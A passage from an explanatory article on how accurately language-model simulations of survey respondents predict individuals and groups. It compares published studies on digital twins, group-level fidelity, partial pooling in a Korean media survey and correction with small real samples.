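A correlation of 0.197 is also low. Even with the best possible rescaling, the predictions would account for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question, compared with 2% for demographics. When individual evidence is this weak, the best prediction stays close to the group average, as it does with an unreliable exam score.

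Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results from their twins. They used a long-running German household panel and tested 500 people's twins on 183 questions left out of the prompts. Accuracy, by Peng and colleagues' measure, rose with the amount of personal information, reaching 0.788 in the best version, and the correlation reached 0.59.

The results most likely differ because some records were more relevant than others. The German test questions came from the same panel as the records, and Park and colleagues' interviews covered many of the subjects in their survey. A personality test is much less informative about whether someone will share a particular article. Even 500 answers about a person are of little use if they have little to do with the question. The three teams also used different models, so relevance may not explain the whole difference.

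### Right about the group, wrong about its members

Many people who run simulated surveys want to know what share of a group would say yes, and don't need to know what any particular person thinks. A simulation can get that share right while predicting individuals badly. For example, if 60 of a group's 100 members support a policy, a simulation can correctly predict 60 supporters but be wrong about who many of them are.

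| Method | Simulated support | Members predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Predict "yes" for everyone | 100% | 60 |
| Assign 60 yeses and 40 noes at random | 60% | 52 on average |
| Use individual evidence that identifies 50 supporters and 30 opponents | 60% | 80 |

Assigning the answers at random matches the group perfectly but predicts fewer members correctly than the first method, which is very wrong about the group. The published figure of 60% can't help because it doesn't show which members are supporters.

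A simulation can also match a whole population while getting the answers of groups within it wrong. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The models answered as members of more than 600 groups, defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status.

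For comparison, the team used the average of all the groups' answers as the prediction for every group. This was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 tests. Its accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 across the four questions, while the median for the models was 0.83. Anyone who had the published average would usually have done better to use it instead of the model.

The models were hardly better at comparing groups than the survey's centre, which is useless for that purpose. The researchers measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the simulation, then checked whether the same pairs were far apart in both. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, the median score was 0.06.

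When the team trained models on national averages from Mexican surveys, the models' answers to other questions moved closer to the Mexican average, but the differences between groups of Mexicans became no more realistic.

The errors run in both directions. Most of the models that da Silva and colleagues tested without extra training made groups too similar. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). A fixed rule for pulling groups closer together would therefore make some simulated surveys more accurate and others less accurate.

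*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) starts from the published national figure instead of asking a model to reproduce it. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how a group differs from it. If it predicts no difference, the group's predicted result is the national result. Imam trained the model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries and tested it on 278 new questions, nearly all from familiar surveys. On average, 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match a group's real results, compared with 5.6% for the national figure alone and 5.1% for a simple statistical model that added each group's usual difference to the national figure.

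The adjustments can also increase the error. On a transport operator's survey, an earlier version of the model raised it from 5.1% to 6.2%. Imam handles this with a rule that compares predictions with real results on half of a survey's questions to determine when to use the model on the rest. For the transport survey, the rule selected the published figure instead of the model almost every time.

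Imam founded the company that develops the model and does not disclose its sources, so nobody can reproduce the results exactly. Simply assuming that each group's last known gap from the national figure had not changed was also more accurate on a set of recent surveys.

### Partial pooling in a Korean survey

In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) compared ten methods of estimating what share of each of 14 groups, defined by sex and age, used services such as YouTube and messaging apps. Kim registered the plan in advance, drew samples of 50 to 800 people from a Korean survey of media use, and compared the estimates with results from the full survey, which had 8,675 people in 2024.

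A sample of 100 leaves about seven people in each group. If two of seven women in their sixties use a service, the direct estimate is 29%, and one more user would raise it to 43%. Partial pooling reduces this noise by estimating all the groups together:

log odds of using the service = overall level + effect of sex + effect of age

The method pulls the estimated effect of each age band towards the average for all bands, by an amount that depends on the data. The estimate for women in their sixties therefore also draws on data from men of the same age and women of other ages.

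Six of the ten methods used no outside figures for the services' popularity, and partial pooling had the lowest average error of those six at every sample size. Its error fell from 8.8 percentage points with 50 people to 3.0 with 800. With 100 people, it was about as accurate as direct estimates from 384 people, according to a curve Kim fitted to the direct estimates.

When the new sample was small, though, repeating the previous year's results unchanged was even more accurate, with an error of 3.7 points. Those results came from 9,699 people who had answered the same questions, and media habits had changed little in a year. When Kim cut the earlier survey down to the size of the new sample, partial pooling on the new sample was more accurate every time. The old figures were better because they came from so many people, so 50 or 100 new interviews were not a good reason to discard them.

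### A group nobody interviewed

Kim made the test harder by removing everyone in one group from the sample and estimating that group's rate from the others. Two language models, Gemini and EXAONE, had produced simulated respondents for the groups. Kim first used the simulated rate as a fixed prior, in the same way that a statistician counts a health authority's rate as a number of earlier patients:

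estimate = (*y* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*)

*n* is the number of real people interviewed in the group, *y* is how many of them use the service, *p* is the simulated rate, and *m* is the number of observations the simulated rate counts as. If the sample includes nobody from the group, *n* and *y* are zero and the estimate is *p*, whatever *m* is. Interviewing more people in other groups doesn't change this, and the average error was 14.4 points with either 50 or 800 people in the sample. Using the sample's overall average for the missing group gave a smaller error.

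Another method estimated how the simulation's error varied with age in the other groups, then subtracted the expected error from the missing group's simulated rate. After seeing the results, Kim added a third method, which used the simulated rates as a predictor in the partial-pooling model, alongside sex and age.

A covariate can be useful even when its figures are wrong. In a simplified example, the simulation gives rates of 70%, 50% and 30% for three age bands, and real interviews in the first two give 60% and 50%. In log odds, the real difference between those two bands is about half the simulated one. If the same holds for the third band, its rate should be about 40%, while a fixed prior would leave it at 30%. Kim's model also uses the effects of age and sex, and it can reduce the covariate's weight to almost nothing if the simulated rates don't match the real ones.

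| Method, with 50 people in the sample | Average error for the missing group (points) |
|---|---|
| Simulated rate as a fixed prior (EXAONE) | 14.4 |
| Partial pooling alone | 11.1 |
| Partial pooling with simulated rate as a covariate (EXAONE) | 10.3 |
| Simulated rate with its expected error subtracted (EXAONE) | 9.5 |
| Partial pooling with simulated rate as a covariate (Gemini) | 8.3 |

The Gemini covariate still helped in larger samples, but its advantage over partial pooling alone shrank to 0.9 points with 800 people. The evidence for it is weaker than for the registered comparisons because Kim designed it afterwards. A more elaborate form of partial pooling, without simulated data, also reduced the error with 50 people to 9.9. All the results come from one survey, and the sample always included people of the other sex in the missing group's age band.

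The comparison still suggests a good way to add a stated rate of unknown quality to a model. If the source also gives rates for groups that have real data, the model can use those groups to estimate how much weight the source should get. A fixed prior sets that weight without this check, even for the group with no data, where the stated rate matters most. The check isn't possible if a health authority supplies one rate for one clinic, so someone still has to judge how reliable that rate is.

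Correcting a stated rate that is already accurate can make it worse. When Kim applied the age-based correction to the previous year's results using 100 new interviews, the error rose from 3.7 to 5.6 points. The old figures had little bias to remove, and the small sample added noise.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, reached a similar conclusion about averages for a whole population. Four ways of simulating answers to American surveys on diet, the economy and politics missed the true average by between 35% and 86%. The team then used 100 real answers to correct the simulations:

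estimate = *w* × average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − *w* × simulated answer) among the 100 people

At full weight (*w* = 1), the errors fell to between 7% and 19%. Choosing *w* from the data reduced them to between 3% and 5%. Most of the improvement came from the real answers. Even with the better weighting, adding the simulations increased precision only as much as one to seven extra interviews would have.

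Weighting cannot correct a rate that comes from a different group. Kim's simulated teenagers were all 19, because the profiles they were based on included nobody younger, while the survey's teenagers were aged 10 to 19. The simulated rates differed from those of real 19-year-olds by 7.5 points and from those of the whole age group by 11.8 points. This is another example of the reference class problem, and a user who saw only the label "teens" would have missed it.

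### When a simulated person replaces a real one

In a real survey, people can contradict what others expect of their group. A Republican who wants higher taxes can say so, but a simulation based on demographics may have her oppose them. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) summarizes earlier research which found that models given a demographic identity often answer as outsiders imagine the group would, particularly for marginalized groups, and make its members too alike.

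Simulated surveys may be least accurate for the people with the most to lose. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's simulated surveys were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion, a policy that *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) describes as part of keeping its work centred on people.

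Simulation is less risky when researchers will check the results with real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, think it can help researchers find confusing instructions or choose which experiment to run. They object to treating simulated answers as evidence about people just because a model has matched human answers in a related study. They cite a large replication of published experiments in which models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in human samples. Some researchers hope to simulate small minorities, elites and people from the past, who are hard or impossible to interview, but errors in the simulation are also hardest to detect for these groups.

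Interviewing a few people may be enough to estimate a simple average. The average answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error to expect from a random sample of ten people.

Better simulations of individuals require more personal information, which people may not want to give for every purpose. Park and colleagues' participants agreed only to academic research, and the team has not released their interviews or the simulations built from them. Imam's method uses group results instead of interviews, but it can't predict what any one member of a group thinks. Imam also warns that people could reinforce stereotypes by reading the method's results as facts about individuals.

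Peng and colleagues mention proposals for digital twins that would negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. A twin that is right about most people, or about the average person, could still accept a job its owner would have refused. The owner can be asked, which is safer than relying on their demographics or past answers.
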